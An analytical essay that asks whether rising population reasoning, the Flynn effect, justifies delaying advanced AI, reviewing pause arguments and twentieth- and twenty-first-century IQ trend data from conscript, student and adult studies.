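# Do population-level reasoning abilities trend upward enough to justify waiting on AI?

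## The argument for waiting and what it assumes

Advanced AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, would force governments, companies and voters to make hard judgments about whether a given system is safe to run, who should control it and how quickly it should spread. One argument for waiting, the trend argument, is that if people keep getting better at reasoning, a later society should handle advanced AI better than today's would. The trend is the rise in average intelligence test scores from one generation to the next for much of the twentieth century, known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn.

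A delay is any deliberate postponement of advanced AI, from a pause of some months to a ban lasting decades. Most people who call for one want time for specific work, such as safety research or a treaty. Under the trend argument, by contrast, nobody has to do anything in particular during the delay, because schools, health and the turnover of generations are supposed to improve people's reasoning.

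### The chain of premises

Written out in full, the argument needs seven claims:

1. Measured reasoning is rising.
2. The scores reflect real reasoning ability.
3. The causes of the rise will continue.
4. The change is large enough to matter within a feasible delay.
5. People who reason better also judge better.
6. Societies of better reasoners make better collective decisions.
7. The gain from those decisions exceeds the cost of waiting.

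Researchers can use records from schools, armies and surveys to check whether test scores are rising or falling. Showing that higher scores reflect greater ability is harder, because people can also improve at a test by getting used to its format. A fair comparison between generations requires measurement invariance, which means the test measures the same thing in the same way in both generations.

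The causes of past gains may also run out. Better nutrition raises scores only until most children eat well, and a country cannot keep adding years of schooling forever. The delay itself could also disturb the trend. One way a pause might backfire, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is through a recession that leaves people more tribal and more inclined to see the world as a fight over fixed resources. AI systems already in use would presumably stay in use, and any effects they have on how people learn and think would continue.

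Better reasoning ability may not lead to better judgment. A person with a high score may still show myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, and may just defend a mistaken view more skilfully. Good individual judgment may also fail to carry over into collective decisions. Two countries of careful thinkers can still race to build a dangerous system if each fears the other will get there first.

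A rough formula makes the structure easier to see:

gain per year of delay ≈ r × v × j × s

Here r is the yearly rise in measured scores, v is the share of that rise that reflects real ability, j is the improvement in individual judgment for each point of real ability, and s is the improvement in collective decisions that follows from better individual judgment. If any of these is zero, so is the gain. If r is negative, the formula gives a loss, and the same reasoning favors deciding sooner, while people still reason relatively well. If the terms are positive but small, whether waiting is justified depends on the harm from waiting, which in Bostrom's timing model consists mainly of deaths that occur before AI can help prevent them.

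The trend argument therefore fails if any one link is broken, but other arguments for delay may still hold. A population whose reasoning has stopped improving could still use ten extra years to test AI systems, write laws or negotiate with rivals, and those reasons for waiting need their own assessment.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on slower growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, had an early dispute over several of these premises online in 2013. Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would give the world a better chance of producing safe AI, and leaned towards yes.

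Yudkowsky pictured a race between research on "friendly" AI, whose goals stay good as it improves itself, and research on AI without that guarantee. Friendly AI research would be mathematical and depend on a long series of insights, each building on the last, so adding people would do little to speed it up. The other research could proceed in many places at once and would gain more from raw computing power. Fast economic growth would therefore help the dangerous kind more, and slow growth would delay its arrival. Yudkowsky said he would prefer worlds in which unfriendly AI arrived by default in 2055 to worlds in which it arrived in 2035. He did not propose trying to slow the world economy, which he thought would be an ineffective use of effort.

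This argument for more time does not depend on reasoning abilities trending upward. People who reason no better than today's would have more years to think.

Christiano replied that growth speeds up some things more than others. Wars, accidents and resource depletion do not speed up as much as the economy does, whereas people everywhere are working to improve education, public discussion and collective decision-making. A faster-growing world would therefore reach any given level of technology after fewer wars and with better-educated people. Christiano calculated that if everything became 1% more efficient, each person would get about 1% more education over a lifetime, because people would not age any faster.

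Yudkowsky pressed for a concrete scenario in which greater competence changed how AI turned out. Christiano thought it odd to demand one, since competence helps in many situations, but he offered several. Someone deciding whether to run an AI correctly chooses to delay. Someone argues that one research direction is safer than another, and listeners are more likely to respond to the argument if it is correct. Someone notices a problem with an approach and changes course. Competent policy-makers might also help AI researchers coordinate, or fund the more safety-conscious projects.

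Yudkowsky had two replies. First, he argued that faster growth also brings the decision sooner. The choice to run or delay an AI would come at a certain level of scientific development, and a fast-growing world would reach that level after fewer years of slow, cumulative thought. Second, he distrusted forecasts in which sensible people take charge at the critical moment, because history books seemed to him full of astonishing stupidity. Another participant wondered whether this was hindsight, and whether smarter people in the same positions would have seen what looks obvious now. That doubt also matters for the trend argument, which assumes that more intelligence would have prevented such mistakes.

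The discussion also raised a sharper version of the question. Suppose the development that took place from 1913 to 2013 had taken 90 years instead of 100, so that the world reached its 2013 level in 2003. Would that world be better or worse prepared for AI? Someone who thinks wisdom comes with development would expect it to be about as well prepared, while someone who thinks wisdom comes with years of reflection would expect it to be worse prepared.

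Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree that better reasoners would help and still disagree about whether waiting would produce them. Christiano attributed the improvement to education and better institutions, which would also slow down if the whole economy did. Delaying only advanced AI would let schools and hospitals carry on as before, so Christiano's concrete cases lend the trend argument some support, even though he was arguing against a slowdown. Yudkowsky wanted more time, but his low opinion of human decision-making weakens the case that later decision-makers would do much better. The debate made him question his conclusion, though he did not give it up.

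Their dispute over probabilities bears on any argument with seven premises. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's case relied on a long list of claims, none of which deserved more than even odds, and put the chance of all of them holding at under 1%. Yudkowsky answered that almost anything looks improbable when treated this way, including events that have already happened. In what he called the unpacking fallacy, a critic splits one route to a moon landing into many steps, ignores the other routes, and forgets that the later steps become likelier once the earlier ones have succeeded.

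Seven independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, have only about a 21% chance of all being true. But the premises of the trend argument are not independent. Evidence that test scores track real ability, for example, would also make it more likely that high scorers judge well. Multiplying guessed probabilities is therefore a poor way to evaluate the argument, and each premise needs its own evidence.

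### Appeals to a wiser society

Some recent advocates of a pause do hope for a wiser society at the end of it. Elmore and De Simone, who direct the campaign group PauseAI US, write that a pause can lead to "a world where we exercise foresight and wisdom" in shaping the future. They list conditions the world might have to meet before anyone considers building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). One is broad consent, for instance through a global referendum. Another is "a cultural shift" that leaves people thinking "more deeply about the future" and extending their moral concern to later generations. They also borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from immediate catastrophe, takes time to work out what it ultimately values.

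This comes close to the trend argument, but Elmore and De Simone do not claim that people are already becoming better reasoners. They treat the cultural shift as a condition for ending the pause, so if it never came, their reasoning would favour pausing longer. The trend argument, by contrast, fails if reasoning does not improve as predicted.

Life Itself's *Position on AI and AI Research* expresses a similar hope, calling for a halt until there has been "widespread reflection and collective decision making to determine a wise course of advance". The organisation also describes a "wisdom gap", a large and growing distance between what technology can do and people's capacity to use it. A growing gap is little evidence that wisdom is rising fast. A halt might stop technology from widening the gap, but people would still have to become wiser to close it.

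Other prominent proposals rest on different grounds. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". The plan would use that time for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, more transparency from AI companies, and a wider spread of power over the technology, none of which requires people to reason better in 2040 than in 2026.

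Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues against building superintelligence. Its closing section, *The choice before us*, leaves open the option of building it later, given strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue". The argument here also rests on safety and on who gets to decide.

The philosophical argument for more time is perhaps the easiest to confuse with the trend argument. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks it likely that at least one serious AI risk cannot be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, possibly of several decades. For instance, protecting people against AI-powered manipulation may require understanding how philosophy makes progress, and comparable fields have moved slowly. Dai's point is that these problems take a long time to solve. Philosophers could still solve them without becoming more able, if they had long enough.

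Michael Dickens makes a broader case for waiting in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*. Post-alignment problems are those that would remain even if developers could make AI do what they intend, such as misuse, extreme concentration of power and moral error. A pause would give people time to work on all of them at once. But in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens concedes that a pause "might not increase our chances" of solving them, because most people do not care about topics such as the welfare of AI systems or wild animals. A well-aligned superintelligence might do better than humans. This weakens the case for expecting a later public to choose well, since better reasoning would not necessarily make people care about such questions.

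A few writers want better reasoners before superintelligence arrives, but they would create them through deliberate intervention. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, have suggested a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition. *The Central Argument Map*, a diagram of the reasoning in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes the claim that cognitive enhancement would help people learn to control a superintelligence. Such enhancement could go ahead whether average scores were rising or falling.

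### What intelligence tests measure

An intelligence test gives people a set of problems, such as completing patterns, defining words or repeating strings of digits. Test designers convert the number of correct answers into an IQ score by comparing it with the results of a large sample of people of the same age. They set the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, at 15. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, with about 68% of people between 85 and 115 and about 2.3% above 130.

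An IQ score shows how well someone did relative to other people. Designers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test, so a population could improve for decades and still average 100 on each new edition. To find a trend, researchers have to compare results on the same questions at different dates, or give the old and new editions to the same people.

Small shifts in an average can have larger effects at the extremes. If the average rose by 3 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people scoring above 130 on the original scale would grow from about 2.3% to about 3.6%. A real population may not shift this way, since a rise may come mostly from people at the bottom.

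People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. The general factor, or g, is a statistical factor that reflects this tendency, and it typically accounts for about 40% to 50% of the differences between people on a broad set of tests. It summarises correlations between test scores and does not identify a particular brain mechanism. Average scores can rise on some tests and not on others, so higher total scores do not necessarily mean higher g.

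Psychologists also distinguish fluid ability, which is solving unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which is using learned knowledge and vocabulary. Pattern puzzles mainly test fluid ability, and vocabulary questions mainly test crystallized ability. Fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while crystallized ability usually holds up much longer. Decisions about advanced AI seem to need both, because the technology is new and judging it also takes some knowledge of institutions, science and past mistakes.

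These abilities change differently over a lifetime, which makes a trend harder to identify. Suppose a survey finds that 30-year-olds solve more pattern puzzles than 70-year-olds. The older group may have lost some ability with age, which is an age effect. Or its members may never have done as well, perhaps because they had less schooling. That would be a cohort effect, one shared by people born around the same time. A pandemic or a new technology might also cause a period effect, which touches people of all ages at about the same time.

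A period effect could change the whole adult population within a few years. A cohort effect spreads as older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. If the relevant adults are aged 20 to 79 and each birth year is about the same size, a ten-year delay replaces only about one sixth of them. Age effects can lower a population's average as the population ages, even if no generation is less able than the one before it.

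Statistics alone cannot fully separate the three. Suppose that a score depends on them in straight lines:

score = a × age + p × test year + c × birth year

Birth year is test year minus age. Adding any number d to a and to c, and subtracting it from p, changes the prediction by d × (age − test year + birth year), which is always zero. Many combinations of effects therefore fit the data equally well, and researchers need an outside assumption to choose between them. A common remedy is to test people of a single age in different years, as armies have done with young conscripts. This removes age from the comparison but leaves cohort and period effects mixed.

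## How much test scores rose in the twentieth century

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by nearly 3 points a decade over the twentieth century, or almost two standard deviations in total. Test designers unintentionally hid the rise by resetting the average with each new edition.

### Detecting a rise

Suppose a group of people averages 100 on a new edition of a test and 106 on an old edition with norms collected 20 years earlier. The group is typical by today's standard and 6 points above what was typical 20 years ago, so average performance has risen by about 6 points, or 0.3 points a year.

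Such a result could arise if people averaged 50 correct answers on the old edition two decades ago, with a standard deviation of 10, and today's group averages 54. The gain is 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 points on an IQ scale where one standard deviation is 15 points.

The group does not have to be average, because only the gap between its two scores matters. Neisser (1997), in *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests*, gives the example of David Wechsler's study of his own revised adult test. Participants averaged 103.8 on the new edition, normed in 1978, and 111.3 on the old one, normed in 1953. The gap of 7.5 points over 25 years again implies a rise of 0.3 points a year.

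Practice can distort this comparison. Neisser reports that children who take the same test twice usually gain 5 or 6 points the second time, and that is about as much as 20 years of the trend. Careful researchers therefore have half the group start with the old edition and half with the new one. They have less control over the samples originally used to set the norms. If the old sample was weaker than the population at the time, the gap will exaggerate the rise.

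Military records avoid both problems. Several countries gave the same reasoning test to nearly all young men for decades, so researchers can compare the number of correct answers directly. In the Netherlands the average rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982. But researchers can learn little about women or older people from conscript records.

As scores rose, norms went out of date, and people tested against old norms scored too high. This matters most in diagnosing intellectual disability, which requires both poor everyday functioning and a test score of roughly 70 or below. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the norms were collected (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*). A score of 74 on 20-year-old norms would become 68. In the United States, that difference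 can decide whether a state may execute a prisoner, because the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002. Courts have typically accepted the correction, although the newest American comparison implies a rise of only 1.2 points a decade, rather than the 3 points the correction assumes.

### Flynn's two papers

Psychologists noticed rising scores long before Flynn did. American draftees in the Second World War scored much higher than those in the First, and psychologists attributed this to more schooling and greater familiarity with tests. Others blamed unrepresentative samples.

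Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, recalls in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that he found the pattern in the early 1980s while looking through test manuals to see whether American military tests agreed with ordinary IQ tests. The manuals reported how the same people had scored on successive editions of a test, and people always scored higher on the older one. For example, children who averaged 100 on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) with norms from 1972 averaged 108 on the edition with norms from 1947 and 1948.

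The *Harvard Educational Review* found this evidence too fragmentary, so Flynn tried to find every study in which the same group had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford-Binet tests, the main IQ tests used in the United States. He found 73 studies, covering 7,500 people aged 2 to 48. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), he reported that white Americans had gained 14 points between 1932 and 1978, at a fairly steady 0.3 points a year.

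Arthur Jensen, a prominent intelligence researcher, had doubts. He wanted mass testing instead of small samples, and tests that had not changed between generations. He also wanted data on people old enough to have reached their peak, in case the young were merely maturing earlier. Finally, he asked for results from tests that depend little on schooling, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Jensen expected no gains on those tests, and Flynn expected very small ones.

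Flynn gathered military and other test records from abroad and published the results in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987). The largest gains were on tests like Raven's. Young men in the Netherlands, Israel and Belgium had gained about 18 to 20 points in a generation of 30 years. Norway had kept pace until 1968, then slowed to 7.5 points a generation. The tests were unchanged and taken at an age when reasoning is near its peak, and these records covered almost everyone in each cohort, so it was hard to dismiss the rise as an accident of sampling.

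The rise of about 3 points a decade on Wechsler tests is an average of very uneven gains across different parts of the test. Flynn's *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (2007) reports that American children gained about 18 points overall on the WISC in 55 years. They gained 24 points on Similarities, where a child says what two things have in common, but only about 3 on vocabulary, arithmetic and general information.

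### A century of results from 31 countries

The broadest estimate comes from *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015), a meta-analysis that pools 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013. Scores on full-scale tests, which mix several kinds of problem, rose by 0.28 points a year on average, or about 29 points over the whole period.

The rise was widespread. Of the changes in scores that Pietschnig and Voracek collected, 90% were upward for full-scale tests, 93% for fluid tests and 100% for spatial tests, which involve tasks such as rotating objects in the mind. But the pace varied. Full-scale scores rose by 0.8 points a decade in the earliest years and by 7.2 a decade from the 1920s to 1935. The rate then fell to 2.1 until 1947, recovered to 3.0 until 1976, and dropped to 2.3 afterward. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect that hunger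 and stress held scores back around the Second World War, though they did not test this.

Gains also slowed at different times on different kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Average gain per decade | Rate before the latest slowdown | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 4.1 points | 4.3 (1952–1985) | 2.2 (1985–2013) |
| Spatial | 3.0 points | not given | not given |
| Full-scale | 2.8 points | 3.0 (1947–1976) | 2.3 (1976–2013) |
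| Crystallized | 2.1 points | 3.0 (1962–1987) | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

Gains in crystallized ability had almost stopped by the late 1980s. This weakens the argument that the upward trend justifies waiting on AI, because that argument depends on more than gains in fluid ability.

Adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests, while crystallized and full-scale gains differed little by age. This is mildly encouraging, because adults will make the decisions about advanced AI. But only 79 of the 271 samples were of adults, and the average age was under 38 in 90% of all samples. The figures are therefore much weaker evidence about people in their fifties and sixties, who hold many senior positions.

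It is also unclear whether scores rose equally across the population. Several studies cited by Pietschnig and Voracek found that scores had become less spread out, as they would if the weakest performers had gained most. But a 2011 study by Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz, described in Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, examined 1.7 million test results from American schoolchildren over 20 years. It found that the top 5% had improved as fast as the general trend. If the weakest performers made most of the gains, the rise would do less to increase the number of exceptionally able researchers and officials.

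### Whether the rise was already slowing

Lisa Trahan and colleagues, by contrast, saw no sign that the effect was shrinking in recent decades in *The Flynn Effect*, a 2014 meta-analysis. They pooled 285 studies in which people had taken two tests normed at different times, and found an average gain of 2.3 points a decade. For Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests published since 1972, the gain was 2.9 points, close to Flynn's original estimate.

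Part of the disagreement probably comes from where the data were collected. Trahan and colleagues compared editions of tests, mostly American ones. Pietschnig and Voracek included military records and results from many other countries, including Scandinavian countries where gains had stopped or reversed. A slowdown in Europe could lower the average international gain while American scores kept rising.

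The size of the gains also depends on the test. The 2.9 figure describes overall scores on broad tests, in which strong gains on one part can hide stagnation on another. Pietschnig and Voracek analysed fluid and crystallized tests separately and found that gains slowed most on the crystallized tests.

The statistical methods also differed. Pietschnig and Voracek fitted straight lines to the data and let the slope change wherever that improved the fit, which makes a change in the trend easier to find. Trahan and colleagues based their figure for modern tests on only 53 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 3.5 points a decade. The rate of 2.3 that Pietschnig and Voracek found after 1976 is at the bottom of that range, so the two results are compatible if American gains held up better than gains elsewhere. For a question about the world's ability to handle AI, the international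 data deserve more weight.

### The puzzle of the average person in 1900

Flynn thought the scores overstated how much brighter people had become. Extrapolating a rise of 3 points a decade back from 2000 gives the average person in 1900 an IQ of 70 by the norms of 2000. At 5 points a decade, Flynn's cautious estimate for American gains on Raven's, the figure is 50. Taken literally, these figures mean that at least half the population in 1900 would have scored low enough for a diagnosis of intellectual disability.

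British scores on Raven's also rose. Psychologists tested one group of adults aged 25 to 65 in 1942 and another in 1992. About 90% of people born in 1877, the oldest in the first group, scored below an IQ of 75 by the standards of people born in 1967, the youngest in the second. Flynn thought this overstated the change, since performance on Raven's declines in old age and the samples were imperfect, but he could not see how to defend a figure below 70%.

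Jensen had written that people with an IQ of 75 or below might follow baseball keenly and still be vague about its rules. Flynn asked whether 70% of late Victorians could have been unable to understand cricket. He also imagined a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 who taught from 1952 to 1982. She would have been brighter than 75% of her senior students at the start of her career and less bright than 75% of them by the end. Flynn doubted that Dutch teachers had noticed such a change.

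Neisser calculated that American children of 1997 would have averaged about 120 on the Stanford-Binet test of 1932. Roughly a quarter would have scored above 130, a level usually labelled "very superior", compared with just over 2% in 1932. Flynn wrote that gains on this scale should have produced "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked".

School results did not rise as much as IQ scores. Scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which many American students take to enter university, fell during the last two decades of the period covered by Flynn's 1984 paper. Pietschnig and Voracek point out that some of that fall may reflect a wider range of students taking the test. But Flynn noted that even scholars who disputed the decline had not found school gains nearly as large as the IQ gains.

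Extending a trend backwards is risky, and the slow gains of the earliest decades suggest that it did not stretch back indefinitely. But the puzzle remains even without extrapolation, because the 29-point gain that Pietschnig and Voracek measured between 1909 and 2013 would put the average person of 1909 at about 71 by 2013 standards. Flynn eventually concluded that people had become better at particular kinds of abstract thinking without becoming more intelligent in general. A well-documented rise in scores (r in the formula for the gain from waiting) may therefore include only a modest rise in real ability (v).

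### What an optimist could have projected in 2000

Someone making a forecast in 2000 had good reason to expect further gains. In 1997 Neisser had described the rise as continuous and roughly linear since testing began, and the gains on Raven's seemed to continue into the 1990s. At 0.3 points a year, people in 2040 would score 12 points higher than people of the same age in 2000. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the share scoring above 130 on 2000 norms would grow from about 2.3% to about 11.5%. By 2100 the gain would be 30 points, and half the population would score above 130.

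In 2007, Flynn called improvement in this century "far from certain", but he later told Scientific American that American gains were still "humming right along" in the twenty-first century. The magazine suggested that people at the end of this century could score nearly 30 points higher if the trend continued, and that it was unlikely to end before then.

At the rates Flynn had found, a fair projection in 2000 would have been that scores on tests like Raven's would rise by about 24 points by 2040, while American children's scores on vocabulary, arithmetic and general information would rise by about 2. Norway's gains had already slowed sharply after 1968, a warning that the rise might not last. Neisser had said plainly that the cause of the rise was unknown, so an optimist could extend the trend but had no good way of telling when it would change.

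## Where intelligence test scores are rising and falling now

Test scores among young people in several rich countries have stopped rising or begun to fall. Older Europeans still score higher than previous generations did at the same age, and scores are probably rising in many poorer countries too, though researchers have measured scores there less well.

Conscript records are the best evidence of score trends, followed by representative samples of students or adults. Volunteer samples are weaker evidence, even when large, because the kind of person who volunteers can change over time. The small groups that publishers test when they update an IQ test are also weak evidence, because a gap of a point or two may be due to chance.

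### Conscripts in Denmark, Norway and Finland

Denmark has given its conscripts the same 78 questions since 1957, covering logical, verbal, numerical and spatial problems. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* (Hegelund, Teasdale and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,556,770 men born between 1940 and 2000, who went before a draft board at about 19. It scales the scores so that men born in 1940 average 100.

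The average score rose by 3.8 points among men born in the 1940s, 2.5 in the 1950s, 1.3 in the 1960s and 0.3 in the 1970s. It peaked at 108.9 for men born in 1980, then fell by 0.6 points among those born in the 1980s and 1.3 among those born in the 1990s. Complete scores exist only for men born before 1959 or after 1986, and Hegelund and colleagues fitted a smooth curve across the gap, so the peak year is an estimate.

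The actual scores for men born in the 1990s look less like a steady decline. They fell by 0.4 points between the 1990 and 1991 birth years and by a full point between 1991 and 1992, as the test moved from a paper booklet to a computer. Scores then stayed level for men born later. The new format may explain much of the apparent fall.

More men now skip the draft board's intelligence test. About 13% of those born in 1987 never went before a board because they had sent in proof of a health problem, and the share is around 20% in the youngest cohorts. These exempted men tend to have characteristics that go with lower scores, so their absence raises the average. Scores have been level since 2010, but this could hide a continuing fall.

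Norway's armed forces have used an unchanged test of figure matrices, word similarities and mathematics since 1954. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) report in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that scores began to fall with men born after 1975, and that the fall also appears between brothers. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) trace the decline mainly to the word and mathematics tests in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*.

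*Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) reviews earlier research that found declines of 2.0 points among Finnish conscripts between 1997 and 2009 and 3.8 points in France between 1999 and 2009. Across nine studies that found a decline, scores fell by 0.4 to 4.3 points a decade. That range covers only places where scores fell, so it cannot show how common declines are.

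### German students

The steepest recent fall in a large representative sample comes from Germany. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) compares 19,474 students aged 15 who took a short reasoning test in 2012, 2018 or 2022 alongside PISA, the OECD's international school test. Each of the 16 questions showed three geometric figures, and students had to work out the rule and choose the next two.

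Scores fell by 5.7 points over the ten years from 2012 to 2022, or by 5.1 points in a statistical model that estimates the underlying ability. Oberleiter and colleagues give lower rates of 5.2 and 4.7 points a decade because they count the period as 11 years. Most of the fall came before 2018. Between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic, scores fell by 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The test moved from paper to computer between 2012 and 2018, when scores fell most. Oberleiter and colleagues checked for measurement invariance, found that the questions worked the same way in all three years, and concluded that the decline was genuine. Their check should detect whether the new format made some questions harder than others. But if working on a screen made every question harder by a similar amount, the result would look like a fall in ability. Scores in Denmark also dropped when testing moved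 to computers, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although the German fall is several times larger.

Even if the whole fall is real, it concerns one skill at one age. It is still striking, because scores on this kind of puzzle made some of the largest gains of the twentieth century.

Much smaller studies can give contradictory results. Eichelberger, Chaouch and colleagues (2024), in *Secular trends in physical growth, biological maturation, and intelligence in children*, followed 236 children in Zurich born between 1978 and 1993. At age 4, the later-born children scored higher, by about half a standard deviation per decade. They scored lower at 9 and 14, and the decline at 14 was slightly larger than the gain at 4. Largely the same children were tested at each age, though the test at age 4 was different. The sample, which came from only 132 families, is too small to establish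 a national trend in either direction.

### The United States

The United States has no recent equivalent of the Danish records. Dworak and colleagues instead studied 394,378 American adults who took a free online personality survey between 2006 and 2018. The survey also included reasoning questions. About 65% of the participants were women, and the median age was 29.

For each year of age from 18 to 60, the researchers compared people who took the survey in different years. They then repeated the comparison with adjustments for education and gender. Converted to IQ points, the average results were:

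| Skill | Yearly change | Yearly change, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Completing letter and number series | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Completing patterns (matrices) | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Verbal reasoning | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Rotating objects in the mind (2011–2018 only) | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| Overall score without rotation | −0.20 | −0.35 |

The declines were largest among 18- to 22-year-olds. At most other ages, the unadjusted overall score fell by less than 0.3 points a year, the rate at which scores rose in the twentieth century.

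The decline is steeper after adjusting for education because later participants had more education, which would normally raise their scores. The adjustment removes a distortion if the survey simply attracted more graduates, but if Americans in general became better educated, it removes part of a real change.

The bigger problem is that the survey's audience changed, which adjustment cannot fix. Dworak and colleagues think many early participants heard about it from an instructor, at a research conference or on an academic website, while later ones came through social media and news articles. The newer samples may simply be closer to average. People who came for a personality test may also have put less effort into the puzzles, but that would not explain why scores rose on mental rotation, the hardest task.

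With rotation included, the adjusted overall score fell by about 0.5 points a year from 2011 to 2018, faster than any of the separate skills in the table. This may be because later participants received a harder mix of questions. Each person answered only some of the questions, and the score was the average of those answers, so a harder mix would lower overall scores even if ability had not fallen.

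Northwestern University's announcement, *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), includes a warning that lower scores do not mean lower mental ability.

Results from the newest Wechsler test for adults, the WAIS-5, suggest a small rise instead. Winter and colleagues report that 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both the WAIS-5 and the previous edition in 2023, averaging 99.7 on the new test and 101.6 on the old one. A gap of 1.9 points over about 15 years is a rise of 1.2 points a decade. Another 98 people, all aged 16, took the WAIS-5 and the 2014 children's test, and their results gave the same rate. An earlier group's scores on the two previous adult editions gave a rate of 2.6 points a decade.

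The exact match between the two new groups is partly luck. The 186 people's scores on the two editions correlated at 0.92, which implies a margin of error of almost 1 point either way on the gap, so the true rise could be from about 0.7 to 1.8 points a decade. For the 16-year-olds, the margin is wide enough to include no rise at all. The publisher also cut the number of subtests in the overall score from ten to seven, which can change the apparent trend because some skills have risen faster than others. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the slowdown.

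Dworak and colleagues cite two other American studies, which show little sign of a strong rise. Jean Twenge and others found that adults' vocabulary scores fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 points a decade from 1974 to 2016, after adjusting for education. Jonathan Platt and colleagues compared teenagers' scores on pattern puzzles from the late 1980s and the early 2000s and found no overall change. Overall, the American evidence fits anything from a slow decline to a slow rise, but a continued gain of 3 points a decade looks unlikely.

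### Older Europeans

Most of these studies test people under 30, but *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* covers 128,610 people aged 50 and over in 22 countries, almost all European. The researchers used results collected between 2005 and 2022 in a long-running survey of ageing, and counted each person only once so that practice could not raise the scores.

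Participants heard ten words and tried to recall them immediately and again later, named as many animals as they could in a minute, and worked out percentages and fractions. On an IQ scale, scores rose by 4.0 points a decade for naming animals, 3.2 for immediate recall, 2.3 for delayed recall and only 0.9 for arithmetic.

Results varied widely between countries. Arithmetic scores rose by 6.7 points a decade in Spain, 3.4 in Denmark and 1.6 in France, but barely changed in Germany. In Croatia, scores fell between 2015 and 2022 on every task except naming animals.

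Education accounts for much of the improvement. Adjusting for age and education shrank the gains in recall by more than half and turned the trend in arithmetic slightly negative.

These gains are compatible with falling scores among the young. Participants were about 63 on average, so their average birth year was around 1941 in the first round of the survey and around 1959 in the last. Danish conscripts born in 1959 scored about 6 points higher than those born in 1941. Older Europeans may now be showing gains that their generation made in youth. If so, average scores among people in their fifties and sixties could keep rising for years after the scores of 19-year-olds have peaked.

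The United States may be an exception. Humboldt University's *The reverse Flynn effect* describes a comparison of memory for events among people aged 45 to 65 in 16 countries, including Mexico and China. Later generations did better in some countries but worse in the United States.

### The highest scorers

In Denmark, the spread of scores narrowed as the average rose, which affects how many people score very highly. The standard deviation fell from 15 points for men born in 1940 to 12.2 for those born in 1980 and 10 for those born in 2000.

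If each generation's scores followed a bell curve, the share above 130 on the 1940 scale would have risen from 2.3% to about 4% for men born in 1980, then fallen to about 1% for men born in 2000. The country would then have a higher average than in 1940 but a smaller share of very high scorers. This calculation is rough, and the test's fixed number of questions may have left the best performers little room to improve.

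British results also suggest losses among higher scorers. Prospect reports that Flynn compared teenagers tested in 1980 with those given the same test in 2008, and found that scores fell by 2 points on average but by up to 6 in the top half. Platt and colleagues found the opposite in the United States, where teenagers with IQs above 130 gained 3.5 points a decade on pattern puzzles and those with IQs below 70 lost 4.9.

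### Which skills are changing

*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference abstract by researchers at the University of Vienna, outlines the broadest attempt to sort the results by skill. The researchers pooled more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025, from over 2 million people, and classified the tests under Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides broad abilities such as fluid reasoning into narrower ones.

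The average change in narrow skills ranged from a loss of about 1 point a decade to a gain of 3 (−0.11 to +0.30 points a year). Pietschnig and Voracek used only four broad categories and found gains in all of them. A broad average can hide declines in narrower skills. But with more than 30 narrow categories and less data in each, some of the most extreme figures may be due to chance.

Because the range covers more than a century, it cannot show whether any skill is rising or falling now. A skill that rose quickly until 1990 and has fallen since could still have a positive average. The researchers also found limited measurement invariance, which they conclude restricts what anyone can infer from the trends.

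Recent studies disagree about which skills are improving. Mental rotation scores rose among American volunteers, but Dworak and colleagues cite research on German speakers that found signs of decline in spatial ability. Oberleiter and colleagues summarise other work on German-language tests that found gains in knowledge and learning efficiency, losses in working memory and spatial orientation, and mixed results for fluid reasoning. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, by Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, reports that overall scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the general factor (g) weakened.

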